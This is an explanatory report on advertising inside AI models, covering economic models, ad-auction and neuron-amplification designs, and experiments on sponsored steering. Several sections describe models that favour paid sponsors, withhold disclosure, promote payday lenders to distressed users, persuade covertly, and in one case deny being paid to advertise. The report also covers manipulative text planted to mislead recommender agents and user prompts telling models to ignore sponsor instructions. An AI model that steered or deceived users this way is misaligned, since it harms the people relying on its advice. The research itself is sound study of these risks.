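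Zoë Hitzig, an economist and poet who spent two years as a researcher at OpenAI, resigned as the test began and explained why in the New York Times. She did not think advertising was wrong in itself, and she expected the first advertisements to follow OpenAI's principles, but she feared that later ones would not. She argued that the company will have strong reasons to override its own rules once much of its income depends on advertising. Facebook had also started with generous promises about users' control of their data. She was especially worried because people had told ChatGPT about their health, relationships and religious beliefs, assuming it had no ulterior motive.

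Hitzig suggested other ways to pay for access, such as having companies that use AI to replace expensive labour subsidise everyone else. She also proposed giving independent bodies binding power over decisions about data. OpenAI's principles, by contrast, are commitments that the company wrote and can change. The changes since February mildly support her view, because they adapt the terms to advertisers' needs, though not yet in the area where she most feared this would happen.

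### When advertising pays for better answers

Both sides in this dispute can be right about different users. Ji and colleagues built a mathematical model of a single platform that sells subscriptions and advertising together. Each plan it offers has a quality q, an advertising intensity α that runs from 0 to 1, and a price T. Quality means capability, such as a stronger model or a larger allowance of messages. Users differ in how much they value it, and θ, also between 0 and 1, measures this. A user's net benefit is

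θ × q(1 − δα) − T

where δ is the share of quality that full advertising destroys. It might do so by making recommendations less suitable, or by making wary users tell the assistant less. The platform's advertising income from that user is

λqα + r(α − α²/2)

λ measures how much advertising income rises with answer quality, for instance because a model that understands a request better can also match it to a better advertisement. The part multiplied by r is earned even if the answers are poor. Providing answers of quality q costs q²/2.

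Without advertising, this platform gives nothing useful to the half of users who value quality least. A decent cheap plan would tempt premium subscribers to switch down, so the platform would have to cut its premium price to keep them. Advertising changes the calculation. For a user in the upper half who sees advertisements, it leads the platform to supply higher quality than before if

λ > δ(2θ − 1)

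Earning advertising income is compatible with improving answers when a better answer brings in more from advertisers than the provider loses in subscription income because advertising damages answers. The two goals conflict for users who value quality highly and would pay to avoid that damage.

Take invented values of δ = 0.5, λ = 0.2 and r = 0.1. The solution then splits users into four groups.

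| Users, by θ | Advertising | Supplied quality, against subscriptions alone | Result for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.3 | Full | Zero either way | No change |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | Full | Higher | Better off |
| 0.7 to 0.84 | Partial | Lower | Worse off |
| 0.84 to 1 | None | The same | Worse off, because the price rises |

Users between 0.3 and 0.5 get a useful service for the first time, which is OpenAI's argument for access. Someone at 0.6 is supplied with a quality of 0.3 instead of 0.2, but advertising destroys half of it, leaving 0.15. This user still comes out ahead because the price falls from 0.11 to about 0.07. Someone at 0.9 pays about 4% more for the same advertisement-free plan, because the plans below it have become worse and the platform can charge more without this person switching.

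Ji and colleagues also find cases where a moderate limit on advertising is better for users overall than either a ban or no limit. A limit reduces the harm from advertising but keeps some of the revenue that pays for the lowest-tier plans, which a ban would remove. When computing gets cheaper, the platform supplies better answers with fewer advertisements, though its total advertising income can still rise.

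The results depend on λ and δ, which nobody has measured for a real assistant. The model also treats δ as fixed, but a real platform can influence it, and might earn more from advertisers by making answers more persuasive than by making them more capable. Advertising income could then rise while the advice got worse, and the formula for λ would not capture this. The main model has only one platform, so users can't leave for a rival. Ji and colleagues also assume that the platform announces its plans and then sticks to them, the assumption Hitzig resigned over.

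## How could payment enter an answer, and would a model go along with it?

OpenAI says advertisers do not influence the replies that appear above ads in ChatGPT. A company that wanted to sell such influence could alter the model's instructions, the documents it retrieves, its choice of words as it writes, its internal activity, or its training. Qiu and Mei reviewed public documentation in May 2026 and found no working product that disclosed an auction for sponsored content inside generated text. Such auctions are researchers' designs so far, but several teams have tested whether models comply when an operator asks them to favour a sponsor.

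| Route | What the buyer gets | Price | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | An instruction to favour its products | A fee, or a commission on each sale | Easy to set up, but not documented in any major assistant |
| Retrieved documents | A better chance that the model writes from its text | An auction that weighs bids by relevance | Proposed |
| Generated text | Influence over the next words, or a slot between paragraphs | An auction for each token, passage, answer or topic | Proposed |
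| Activity inside the model | Amplification of the units that promote its brand | A menu of prices for different strengths | Proposed |
| Training | A model that is better at selling | No price per mention, since the merchant adopts the whole model | In use on merchants' own sites |

### An instruction in the system prompt

The simplest method is to add one sentence to the system prompt, such as the request to favour certain airlines in Wu and colleagues' imaginary booking service. The sponsor might pay a flat fee or a commission on each sale. The operator can change sponsors in a minute without altering the model.

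The sentence is a crude product to sell, though, because the model's response to it is hard to predict. An airline can't know whether it has bought ten or fifty extra recommendations in every hundred. *LLM Advertisement based on Neuron Auctions* raises a similar objection, that prompts don't let the platform set how strongly the assistant promotes each of several competing brands.

### Paid weight in retrieval

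An operator could also sell weight in the choice of documents that an assistant retrieves. The design in *Ad Auctions for LLMs via Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024) starts from the probability that retrieval would pick each advertisement if all advertisers bid the same. Bids then tilt those probabilities. In a simple version, the chance that the assistant names an advertiser is

(its bid × its relevance) ÷ (the total of bid × relevance for all advertisers)

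Suppose a traveller asks for a quiet hotel in Lisbon. Hotel A has a relevance of 0.6, and hotel B, which is above a nightclub, has 0.3. With equal bids, the assistant names A two-thirds of the time and B one-third. If A bids $1 a click and B bids $3, relevance times bid is 0.6 for A and 0.9 for B, so the assistant names B 0.9 ÷ 1.5 = 60% of the time. B's higher bid nearly doubles its chance of being named, although it is half as relevant as A.

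A search auction also multiplies bids by a measure of relevance, but the highest score wins. Because the choice here is random, A still appears in 40% of replies, and no single reply that names B looks suspicious.

The price should give B no reason to bid less than a click is worth to it. A standard solution in auction theory is to charge the winner the lowest bid that would still have won. That amount varies with the random draw, but in this example B would pay about $1.05 a click on average when it won, and A about 42 cents.

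In this design, the bids affect only which advertisement the software picks. A higher bid therefore buys more frequent mentions but doesn't change how warmly the assistant describes the hotel. However, the model writes from material the advertiser supplied, and hotel B is unlikely to say much about the nightclub in its brochure.

### Auctions over the text itself

*Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* sorts other researchers' proposals by what advertisers bid on. Some proposals auction single tokens or short passages. In one kind of token auction, the platform has a set of next-token probabilities tailored to each advertiser and averages the sets, giving more weight to higher bids. For example, if an airline bids $3 and its set gives the airline's name a 90% chance of coming next, while a hotel chain bids $1 and its set gives that name a 10% chance, weighting by bid gives the name a chance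 of (3 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.1) ÷ 4 = 70%. The platform then repeats this for the next token.

This allows very fine control, but it slows the reply, and readers may find the advertising hard to recognise. Because the model writes the advertising text on the spot, it can also invent facts about the product, and nobody can check the wording in advance.

Other proposals have advertisers bid on a whole question or answer. That avoids the token-by-token work, but an airline bidding on a plan for a week in Lisbon would have to put one value on the flights, hotels and restaurants together. Both approaches typically show advertisers what the user wrote, which may be private.

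*Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* proposes a design meant to avoid these problems. The model first writes an answer without advertising. Advertisers have already bid on broad topics, such as airlines or hotels, and the platform estimates how well each topic fits each gap between passages. If a gap has an 80% chance of concerning airlines and a 20% chance of concerning hotels, an airline that values those topics at $2 and $0.50 would value the gap at 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0.5 = $1.70. The platform fills the gaps with pre-screened, labelled advertisements. Each winner pays an amount equal to the value that the other advertisers lose because it took the space. A laptop ran a simulated auction with 100,000 advertisers and 100 gaps in about 1.25 seconds.

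The topics are coarse, so a budget airline's bid for "airlines" is the same whether the traveller wants business class or the cheapest seat. But the design leaves every sentence of the answer unchanged, so this is placement rather than persuasion. *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied where people would want such an advertisement, using 258 conversations and keeping the answer and the advertisement's core message fixed. The places where people noticed the advertisement most tended to be less popular overall. Labelling it as sponsored shifted people's preference towards the end of the answer, where ChatGPT puts its card.

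### Turning up a brand inside the model

Neuron auctions change the model's internal activity while it writes, without changing the prompt. A language model contains many small units called neurons, and the activity of each is a number that software can multiply. The method looks for neurons that make a particular brand name more likely. It has the model complete several differently worded sentences that the name would finish, estimates each neuron's contribution to the name, and subtracts its contribution to competitors' names.

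To promote a hotel chain, the platform multiplies the activity of the chain's highest-ranked units each time the model chooses a token. Doing this for several brands at once can raise the total activity so much that the model gets stuck repeating itself, so the software then scales the total back to its original level. In the experiments, different brands relied on largely separate units, so the platform could promote one with little effect on another.

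Advertisers buy a number of amplified units. Each advertiser sees a menu of strengths and prices, and a neural network sets the prices according to what the other advertisers bid. Suppose a weak boost gives a hotel chain a 2% chance of a click and costs 1 cent, while a strong boost gives a 3% chance and costs 4 cents. A chain that values a click at $2 gains an average of 3 cents from the weak boost and 2 cents from the strong one, so it buys the weak one. A chain that values a click at $5 gains an average of 9 cents from the weak boost and 11 cents from the strong one, so it buys the strong one. An advertiser gains nothing by misstating what a click is worth, because its own bid does not affect the prices it sees.

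The platform also considers the answer's quality when it sets prices, which discourages boosts that make the text worse. This safeguard relies on a language model's score for how helpful and coherent the answer is. A smooth, plausible answer that recommends the wrong hotel might score well, since the text may not reveal that a better one exists. An outsider who obtained the system prompt and every retrieved page would find no trace of the payment either.

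### Training a model to sell

Training can have a similar effect, and a version of it is already in use. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) describes Javo, a sales assistant for merchants' own websites made by Tannenbaum's employer. The company trained an openly available model on 4.6 million commercial conversations, then used preference training on 190,000 pairs of replies, with the two replies in each pair taken from similar points in different conversations. The preference training favoured replies that came before some progress towards a sale, such as a booking or a stated intention to buy, over replies that came before the customer stalled or left.

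Tannenbaum compared Javo with GPT-5.2 on 100 websites between May and September 2026. Both models had the same system prompt, tools, product information and chat window. Among visitors who used the chat, Javo's rate of purchases, bookings and other conversions was 21.6% higher (95% confidence interval 16.9% to 26.3%). The company has an interest in the result, but the design addresses the right question. If the figure holds, the choice of model had a substantial commercial effect even with the same system prompt.

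A visitor to a furniture shop's website expects its assistant to sell furniture, and Javo's training also taught it not to invent discounts or product claims. Users of a general assistant may not expect it to be trained to raise advertising income. Qiu and Mei mention proposals that train a model to allocate advertisements and write the answer together, but training is an awkward way to serve individual advertisers because a developer can't retrain a large model for each one or remove an advertiser's influence when its budget runs out. Training is better suited to promoting a company's own products or making users more willing to buy in general.

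### Outsiders who pay the operator nothing

A seller can also influence answers without a deal with the company that runs the assistant. It can write web pages for models to find and cite, as sites have long done for search engines. Qiu and Mei cite research in which such writing made chosen sources more visible in models' answers, and other research in which sellers gained market share among shopping agents by rewording their product descriptions. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) tested a more dishonest method. It gave the weaker options in a list invented text that plays on models' biases, and found that even capable models could be led to pass over the best option. The tests covered shopping, recruitment and academic choices.

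Payment can also enter an answer through tools. Many assistants can call outside services, such as a price search, through a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol. The text a service returns to the model may contain advertisements. In *Ads for Agents*, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) looked for such advertisements in November 2026. Of 101,363 server addresses that responded without a login, 579 (0.57%) showed evidence of advertising, and 226 of those returned advertisements when the researchers queried them.

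The practice is rare but poorly disclosed. Only 9.3% of the 6,499 advertisements carried an explicit sponsored label, and about 65% of the links hid their destination. The advertisements changed when a question about the same subject showed an intention to buy, but each tool's disclosure stayed the same. Server operators had inserted just over half of the advertisements whose origin the researchers examined, mostly as commission-earning links. The researchers could not tell who had inserted most of the rest.

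In such cases, the assistant's operator may earn nothing and not know about the payment. A promise to keep the operator's own advertisers out of answers would not cover these advertisements. The study examined only the text that the tools returned, so it does not show how many of the advertisements reach users. The model might drop an advertisement, or drop only its label. The count is also a minimum, because nearly 160,000 other addresses required a login.

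### What models did when an operator asked

Wu and colleagues tested the simplest route, an instruction in the system prompt. They turned their seven conflicts between user and company into three sets of experiments. The main set covered 23 models from seven families, with 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning level and type of user. A traveller asked for a flight recommendation, and the assistant could suggest a sponsoring airline's flight or one that cost little more than half as much. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive, sponsored flight more than half the time. Rewording the instruction made no significant difference.

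The study's newest models date from late 2025. Four of them behaved very differently from one another, and none did well on everything.

| Model | Recommended the expensive sponsored flight | Did not disclose the sponsorship | Mentioned a sponsored study service | Promoted payday lenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 35–38% | 47% | 60% or more |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 81–99% | 0% | 60% or more |
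| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 65–74% | 39% | 60% or more |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 95–100% | 25% | 0–1% |

The disclosure figures come from an experiment in which the user had already asked to book with a non-sponsoring airline. Grok 4.1 Fast brought up a sponsored alternative every time, and GPT-5.1 did so in 81% to 94% of trials, depending on the type of user and the reasoning level. The rates in the table count only replies that mentioned the alternative. Across all models, 65% of those replies did not disclose the sponsorship, and 21% left out the price.

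Wu and colleagues detected no false statements about the flights' prices, durations or stopovers. The models influenced the choice by what they emphasised and left out. Grok 4.1 Fast described the sponsored flight more favourably about 95% of the time, while Claude 4.5 Opus almost never did. Because the researchers chose the sponsors at random, an even-handed assistant should have described the sponsored flight more favourably no more than half the time.

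In the study-service experiment, a student asked for help with a maths problem. Every model tried to solve it, which eases the worry that an assistant would withhold help to send people to a sponsor, but most also mentioned the sponsor. In the lending experiment, the user was in serious financial trouble and the sponsors were payday lenders, which offer short-term loans at very high cost. Of the ten models tested, only Claude 4.5 Opus generally avoided promoting them.

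### Richer and poorer travellers

The travellers' requests contained clues to their wealth, such as their occupation. The gap between well-off and poorer users averaged 15.5 percentage points but varied widely between models. Gemini 3 Pro never recommended the expensive sponsored flight to poorer users, whereas Grok 4.1 Fast did so 80% of the time. Claude 4.5 Opus treated the two groups almost alike. When models reasoned before answering, they recommended the sponsored flight 17.5 percentage points more often to well-off users and 9 points less often to poorer users, though the fall for poorer users could be due to chance.

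The travel blog View from the Wing has questioned whether this counts as mistreatment. Its post *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights* points out that the study treats the cheapest flight as the best, and that a richer traveller may well prefer to pay more for a better airline. Because sponsorship was assigned at random, real differences between airlines can't explain the average result. A model might still have taken the higher price as a sign of a better flight and assumed that a surgeon would want it, a guess that would sometimes be right in a real booking.

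*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated this part of the study with GPT-3.5 Turbo and found that the size of the commission had much less effect than the user's wealth. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the rate of sponsored recommendations by no more than 7 percentage points, while raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased it by 78 to 80 points. The model behaved more as if the instruction were a default, which it dropped when the user plainly could not afford the flight. It was evidently not maximising the company's earnings.

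### Asking for a comparison table

Maier and colleagues also reran the main experiments in May 2026 with two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, and ten open-weight models, which anyone can download. The sponsored flight cost $1,200 to $1,500 and the other $500 to $700. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time and the OpenAI models 53%. As in the original study, models recommended it to well-off users more often, and all ten open-weight models did so.

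The researchers then added a short request to the user's message and measured what happened to sponsored recommendations.

| What the user added | Open-weight models | OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Ignore any instruction to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
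| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

The table request worked better than anything the researchers tried on the operator's side. Telling GPT-4o in the system prompt to consider only the customer's interests reduced its rate from 45% to 26%, while the user's request for a table reduced it to zero. In Wu and colleagues' study, similar instructions to put the customer first backfired with GPT-5.1, which then often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time.

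The title *Just Ask for a Table* makes the remedy sound more general than it is. The request that worked best also told the model to choose the cheapest acceptable flight, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of the table from that of a clear rule. Travellers who care about comfort as well as price would need a different rule, which might leave the model more room to favour a sponsor. The model was also given both flights, and a table can't include a flight that the operator has removed from the search results.

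Maier and colleagues did not try these requests on payday loans. Without the requests, the open-weight models promoted payday lenders in 958 of 1,000 trials and the OpenAI models did so in all 200. The counts come from a keyword search that also picks up advice against such loans, but a manual check suggested that this inflated them by less than 2%. The researchers argue, plausibly but without having tested it, that comparison would help little here because someone in financial distress is in no position to shop around.

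The replication also gives a reason to treat precise rates with caution, because the results depended on which language model Maier and colleagues used to classify the replies. For the same 1,000 replies, the rate of sponsored recommendations was 47%, 65% or 71% depending on the classifier, and estimates of hidden sponsorship ranged from 5% to 34%. When an early version of their software gave the classifying model too little room to answer, the rate of sponsored recommendations came out at 4.7%. The finding that steering nearly disappeared after the table request was more robust, since it held with all three classifiers.

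### Working for the platform or for the user

In Wu and colleagues' tests, the operator openly asked for favours, but a smaller change to the prompt may also matter. According to Pouryousef and colleagues' summary of the evidence, a "Sponsored" label normally makes an AI agent less likely to choose a product. In a September 2026 paper, Davood Wadi and Yu Ma found that this effect weakened when the system prompt said that the agent worked for a booking platform. An operator might therefore shift an agent's choices just by telling it whom it works for.

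A label offers limited protection even when the agent is shopping for the user. *CAVEAT* (2026) tested a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol at a low reasoning setting, in a simulated shop whose platform placed its preferred products in labelled slots near the top of the search results. With these slots, the agent bought the best product 63.3% of the time, down from 100% without them. Moving an inferior product into a sponsored slot raised its purchases from none in 60 trials to 48. The label may have discouraged purchases while the high position encouraged them more strongly.

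### Steering by choosing the question

An assistant can also steer people through the questions it asks before recommending anything. For example, someone might be choosing between two pairs of headphones with the same battery life, one with better sound and the other more comfortable. The assistant asks whether comfort or battery life matters more. If the person cares most about sound and a little about comfort, they truthfully answer "comfort". The assistant then recommends the comfortable pair, which fits that answer, even though the person would be better off with the better-sounding pair.

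Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, tested this with GPT-6 Sol and a simulated shopper. One copy of the model asked a question, and a second copy, which had no information about the sponsor, made the recommendation. When the first copy had a neutral instruction, the second chose the sponsored product in 40% of 40 cases. The rate was the same when the instruction mentioned that the platform benefited from one product but told the first copy to remain helpful. It rose to 70% when the instruction told the first copy to ask about the sponsored product's strength and not about its rival's.

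The result for the mild instruction is encouraging, but it doesn't show that newer models would resist the prompt that Wu and colleagues used. In Li's test, the instruction could affect only the question, because the copy that made the recommendation was never given it. The test was also small, and all its products followed one template. More worryingly, the slanted conversations ended in recommendations that looked sound. A language model checked 20 of the recommendations and judged all of them consistent with what the shopper had said.

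### Obeying an instruction and receiving one

View from the Wing objects mainly that researchers wrote the prompts in Wu and colleagues' study. The results do not show that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok steer users in normal use. The models followed an instruction, as their developers generally want them to.

This is correct, and it limits what such experiments can establish. For a real user to encounter this kind of steering, an operator must give the instruction and the model must follow it. If 2% of booking assistants had such an instruction and their models followed it half the time, about 1% of recommendations would favour the sponsor. If every booking assistant had one, the figure would be 50%. Wu and colleagues measured only the second step, and outsiders have little means of measuring the first because system prompts are hidden. The reported rates also show only how often models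 chose the sponsored flight when instructed to favour it. To measure commercial influence as Qiu and Mei define it, one would have to subtract how often models chose that flight without the instruction.

The experiments are relevant to the many companies that build booking, shopping and advice services on the same models and write their own system prompts. The models would give those companies' customers little reliable protection, so Wu and colleagues want to hold the websites responsible as well as the models' developers. The experiments are not evidence about ChatGPT's own advertisements, which OpenAI says it selects in a separate system.

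Following an instruction to promote something can be acceptable. A hotel's guests would expect its assistant to recommend the hotel's own restaurant. The payday loans are harder to excuse. The system prompt told the models to promote the lenders when "doing so is necessary for the user's benefit". A model could have followed that instruction exactly without mentioning a lender, but most of them promoted one anyway.

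## Do sponsored conversations change what people choose, and do people notice?

Many models will favour a sponsor when an operator asks them to, but the sponsor gains nothing unless people follow the advice. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested whether people do. The study ran in January and February 2026 with 2,012 people in the United States who regularly read e-books. Each chose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 real Kindle titles, priced between $3 and $10, believing they would receive it.

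### The book experiment

The software randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so sponsored books were no better or worse than the rest on average. People unaffected by the promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Some participants used an ordinary search page, which listed ten books at a time with two sponsored ones at the top. Others described what they wanted to a chatbot, which searched the catalogue and got back the five closest matches, one of them sponsored. The chatbot ran on one of five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

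Each of the five groups had about 400 people and saw a different kind of promotion.

| Group | How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Reported any steering | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | Put them at the top of the results | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% |
| Chat placement | Showed them first in the chat, with their original descriptions | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
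| Chat persuasion | Told the chatbot to persuade people to choose them | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| Labelled persuasion | Did the same, but with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% |
| Concealed persuasion | Told the chatbot to persuade people without letting them notice | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% |

Replacing the search page with a chatbot made little difference by itself, and the 4.4-percentage-point gap between the two placement groups could be due to chance. Telling the chatbot to persuade people had a large effect. Out of every 100 people, about 27 chose a sponsored book when the chatbot only showed it first, and about 61 did when it also argued for the book. Persuasion therefore changed the choices of roughly 34 of the 73 people who would otherwise have chosen something else. The five models did not differ significantly in how persuasive they were.

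Salvi and colleagues predicted that disclosing the sponsorship would weaken the persuasion. They warned the labelled group that the chatbot would promote some books and marked each of those books. The share choosing a sponsored book was 5.7 points lower than in the unlabelled group. But the confidence interval runs from a fall of 15.2 points to a rise of 3.8, so the labels may have done nothing or may have removed a good part of the effect. The unlabelled group took part in January and the labelled group in February, so the labels may not have been the only difference between them.

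Chatbots that had to hide that they were promoting the books had somewhat less influence, because they promoted them less forcefully. Even so, people who talked to these chatbots chose sponsored books far more often than people in either placement group.

### How the chatbots changed people's minds

The researchers analysed the chatbots' descriptions of each book using language models whose judgements they had checked against human coders'. In the unlabelled persuasion group, descriptions of sponsored books averaged 67 words longer than those of other books. They were also 96 percentage points more likely to use superlatives or emotional language, and 65 points more likely to tie the book to the reader's own tastes. Provably false praise was rare.

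The chatbots also presented the other books less favourably. They attached caveats or warnings to them 55 percentage points more often than to sponsored books, and gave them flat, minimal descriptions 42 percentage points more often. People were more likely to choose a sponsored book in conversations where the chatbot did this, and the link was stronger than for any kind of praise.

This is a correlation, because the chatbots chose their own tactics and may have used more caveats with people who were easier to sway. Lavish praise was also so common that its effect was hard to measure. Still, the result suggests that a lukewarm remark about a competing hotel could sway a traveller more than praise for the recommended one, so a traveller who checks only whether the praise is true may miss what influenced them.

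### What the detection scores measure

After choosing a book, participants said whether they had noticed any bias or promotional steering. Those who said yes named the books they thought the system had favoured, and their score was the share of those books that were sponsored. Everyone who said no scored zero. The detection score is the average for the whole group.

In the unlabelled persuasion group, 22.3% of people reported steering, and on average 80.1% of the books they named were sponsored. Multiplying the two gives the score of 17.9%. The score is low mainly because few people became suspicious, since those who did were usually right about which books the chatbot was pushing. When the chatbot concealed its purpose, 14.6% reported steering, which is not reliably more than in the placement groups.

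Some of the suspicion had little to do with the sponsored books. In the search group, 11.7% of participants reported steering. Only 24.4% of the books those participants named were sponsored, about the same as if they had guessed.

The labelled group's score of 35.1% is harder to interpret. The researchers had warned everyone in the group and labelled the books, yet only 39.9% said they had noticed bias or steering. Many of the others may have seen the labels and thought them normal for a shop, without concluding that the advice itself was slanted. Salvi and colleagues suggest a similar explanation. If they are right, the score doesn't mean that two thirds of people overlooked the labels.

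### Whether the readers were worse off

Participants could then keep their book or take $1 instead. In a pilot, almost everyone had taken the money when the offer was $2. At $1, between 30.3% and 38.7% of each group kept the book, and the differences between groups could be due to chance. The researchers then explained the study's real purpose, revealed which books were sponsored, and let everyone choose again.

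The share of people who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three persuasion groups and by 3.2 points in the chat placement group. In the search group it fell by 1.2 points, which could be due to chance. Of the 404 people in the unlabelled persuasion group, 26 switched from their book to the dollar at this stage and 5 did the reverse.

Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots redirected people without making them value their choice less. If the chatbots had pressured people into taking books they didn't want, more people should have preferred the dollar. The survey answers also support this conclusion, since all five groups were about equally confident that their book suited them.

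This is a fair reading of the data, but it doesn't show that the steering is harmless. People decided whether to keep the book minutes after reading the chatbot's praise and before reading any of the book itself, so someone talked into a dull novel would also have wanted to keep it. Choosing the sponsors at random also removed the most obvious source of harm. In the flight experiments by Wu and colleagues, by contrast, the sponsored option cost nearly twice as much as the alternative.

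The dollar test would also have struggled to detect a slightly worse match. Roughly two thirds of participants preferred $1 to a book from a catalogue with an average price of $7.40, so most evidently didn't care much about the book they had picked, whoever had recommended it.

### Which products the conditions resemble

The labelled card that ChatGPT shows below a reply is closest to chat placement, because the payment doesn't change what the assistant writes about the options. The sponsored book in the experiment had no label and came first among the chatbot's own recommendations, which should have made it more effective than a labelled card at the end. But the book kept its original description, while a card has a headline and picture chosen by the advertiser, which should make the card more effective.

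With that caution, the experiment gives no sign that placing an advertisement in a chat steers people much more than placing it in search results. It is weaker evidence of how much placement affects choices in either setting. The search group picked sponsored books hardly more often than chance would predict, yet position clearly affected which hotels people clicked on in Expedia's randomly ordered lists.

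OpenAI's Sponsored Agent, a labelled chatbot that speaks for an advertiser, is closer to labelled persuasion. The 55.5% figure may overstate how persuasive the agent is, because people have to open it deliberately and know which company it represents. The chatbot in the experiment looked like a shop assistant with a whole catalogue to choose from, so its caveats about rival books may have seemed disinterested. A hotel's own agent would have more difficulty making a warning about another hotel seem neutral.

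Amazon's Rufus resembles chat placement if the text it writes beside a sponsored product only repeats facts from the listing, but labelled persuasion if the text includes arguments for buying it. The unlabelled persuasion group matches the imaginary booking service whose hidden instructions favoured certain airlines. It would also match Elon Musk's plan for paid suggestions in Grok if those suggestions carried no label.

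### Advertisements woven into everyday replies

People often use assistants for things other than shopping. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) studied this with 179 people, who used a chatbot for tasks such as planning meals or drafting a cover letter. They thought the study was about the chatbot's personality. For about two thirds of them, the chatbot included brand names in its replies, nearly eight times per conversation on average. Half of that group also saw a small "Sponsored" link in the corner of each reply that contained an advertisement.

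In the groups with advertisements, 67% to 88% of people noticed products or brands, but fewer recognised them as advertising. One participant assumed that the chatbot mentioned Coursera and LinkedIn because they were popular and trustworthy. Others mistook the advertisers' links for references.

People rated GPT-4o with unlabelled advertisements as the most credible and most helpful version, ahead of GPT-4o with no advertisements. Each version had only about 30 users, so the order might well change in a larger study. But if it holds, a company could not tell from its users' ratings that the advertisements were a problem.

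The GPT-4o version with labelled advertisements got lower ratings than the one with unlabelled advertisements. In *Ads That Talk Back*, the published version of the study, Tang, Sun and colleagues report that 51.7% of those shown the link noticed it and that two people clicked on it. About 18 people asked the chatbot itself about the advertisements, and most wanted them removed. One was angry because the chatbot had denied being paid to advertise. Another found that the cover letter the chatbot had drafted included a sentence about making classroom materials with Canva, a design service.

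Ai and colleagues avoided this kind of damage by moving only the advertisement and leaving the answer unchanged. Their annotators compared pairs of replies, making 18,576 judgements on questions such as which reply read more smoothly and which seemed less manipulative.

The researchers also asked eight leading language models to make the same judgements. Even the most consistent models reversed about a quarter of their decisions when the two replies swapped places, so developers can't yet use models in place of people to find out what users will tolerate. Every reply in the study contained an advertisement, so the results don't show how many people would have preferred a reply without one. The question about clicking also told annotators to suppose they had to click on one of the two.

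### Why studies disagree about labels and trust

In the book experiment, a warning and labels made no clear difference to what people chose. In the study by Tang and colleagues, a label made people trust the chatbot less. Ji and colleagues cite another experiment, by Qin, Lin and Zhang (2026), in which an advertising disclosure on a product users had explicitly asked for made them trust the AI less because it seemed less neutral.

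These results conflict less than they appear to, because trusting an adviser differs from following its advice. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) measured both in one experiment, using a chatbot that flattered its users. Explicit warnings about the flattery lowered trust by 0.11 to 0.18 SD but had little effect on how far people followed the advice. A label that said only that the adviser was an AI changed neither. People can trust a chatbot slightly less and still choose the book it suggests, especially when they have no other suggestion.

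Labels also differ in how much they reveal. A reader who sees "Sponsored" learns that someone has paid to promote this book, but not that the faint praise for the other four books was part of the same sales pitch. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tested an interface that exposed the manipulative tactics of the agent people were talking to. People with the interface rated the agent's intentions at 3.51 on average, compared with 5.02 among people without it. This difference of 0.84 SD is several times larger than the effect of the warnings about flattery, though the two experiments used different chatbots and questions.

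The debriefing in the book experiment supports this explanation. It had as strong an effect on people who had seen the labels as on people who had not, and about 5% of each group gave up their books. If the labels had already made the chatbot's purpose clear, the debriefing should have changed fewer minds in the labelled group.

People's predictions of their own behaviour are even less reliable. Zappi's *Consumers open to AI ads, but trust and personalization risks remain* reports that 43% of survey respondents said they would probably click through to an advertiser's website after seeing a relevant advertisement in an assistant. Tang and colleagues recorded actual behaviour and found that 7 of their 179 participants clicked on any link in the chatbot's replies. Their chatbot was a research tool and its advertisements were often irrelevant, so the true rate for a commercial assistant could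 be higher, but it is unlikely to be close to 43%. The same doubt applies to the 60% of free users who told Zappi they would keep using an assistant with advertisements, and to the 17% who said they would switch to another one.

### From a paid study to a real shop

The readers in the book experiment were choosing a cheap item and weren't spending their own money. They were paid $2 for a task that took about 11 minutes, had agreed in advance to take part in studies that involve deception, and were asked not to look the books up elsewhere. A person booking a $1,500 flight has more reason to resist a sales pitch and can open a comparison site, which Maier and colleagues regard as one of the main defences against sponsored recommendations. These differences suggest that persuasion would redirect fewer than half of the buyers of an expensive product.

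Other features of the experiment could have made the effect smaller than it would be in practice. The chatbot had to promote whichever book the software had picked, whereas a real advertiser would pay to reach the people most likely to want its product. The participants also used the chatbot only once. Someone who has relied on an assistant for a year may trust it more than a new user would, or may have learned to take its enthusiastic recommendations less seriously.

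Trials on working websites remove some of these limits, because the customers spend their own money. Tannenbaum, whose employer makes the sales assistant Javo, compared it with having no assistant. Across the sites that took orders or bookings, Javo raised revenue per visitor by 10.0% (95% confidence interval 5.1% to 14.9%), including visitors who never opened the chat. On 20 sites that also had human staff answering chats, 11.26% of the people who talked to Javo bought, booked or enquired seriously, compared with 11.20% of those who talked to a person. Each conversation with Javo cost 1.8% as much as one with a person.

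Tannenbaum also cites a trial by Fang and colleagues (2025) on a large international shopping platform, where a chatbot that answered questions before a purchase raised sales by 16.3%. Return rates did not rise in that trial, and in Javo's trial they stayed within limits set beforehand. Both results suggest customers did not regret most of the extra purchases.

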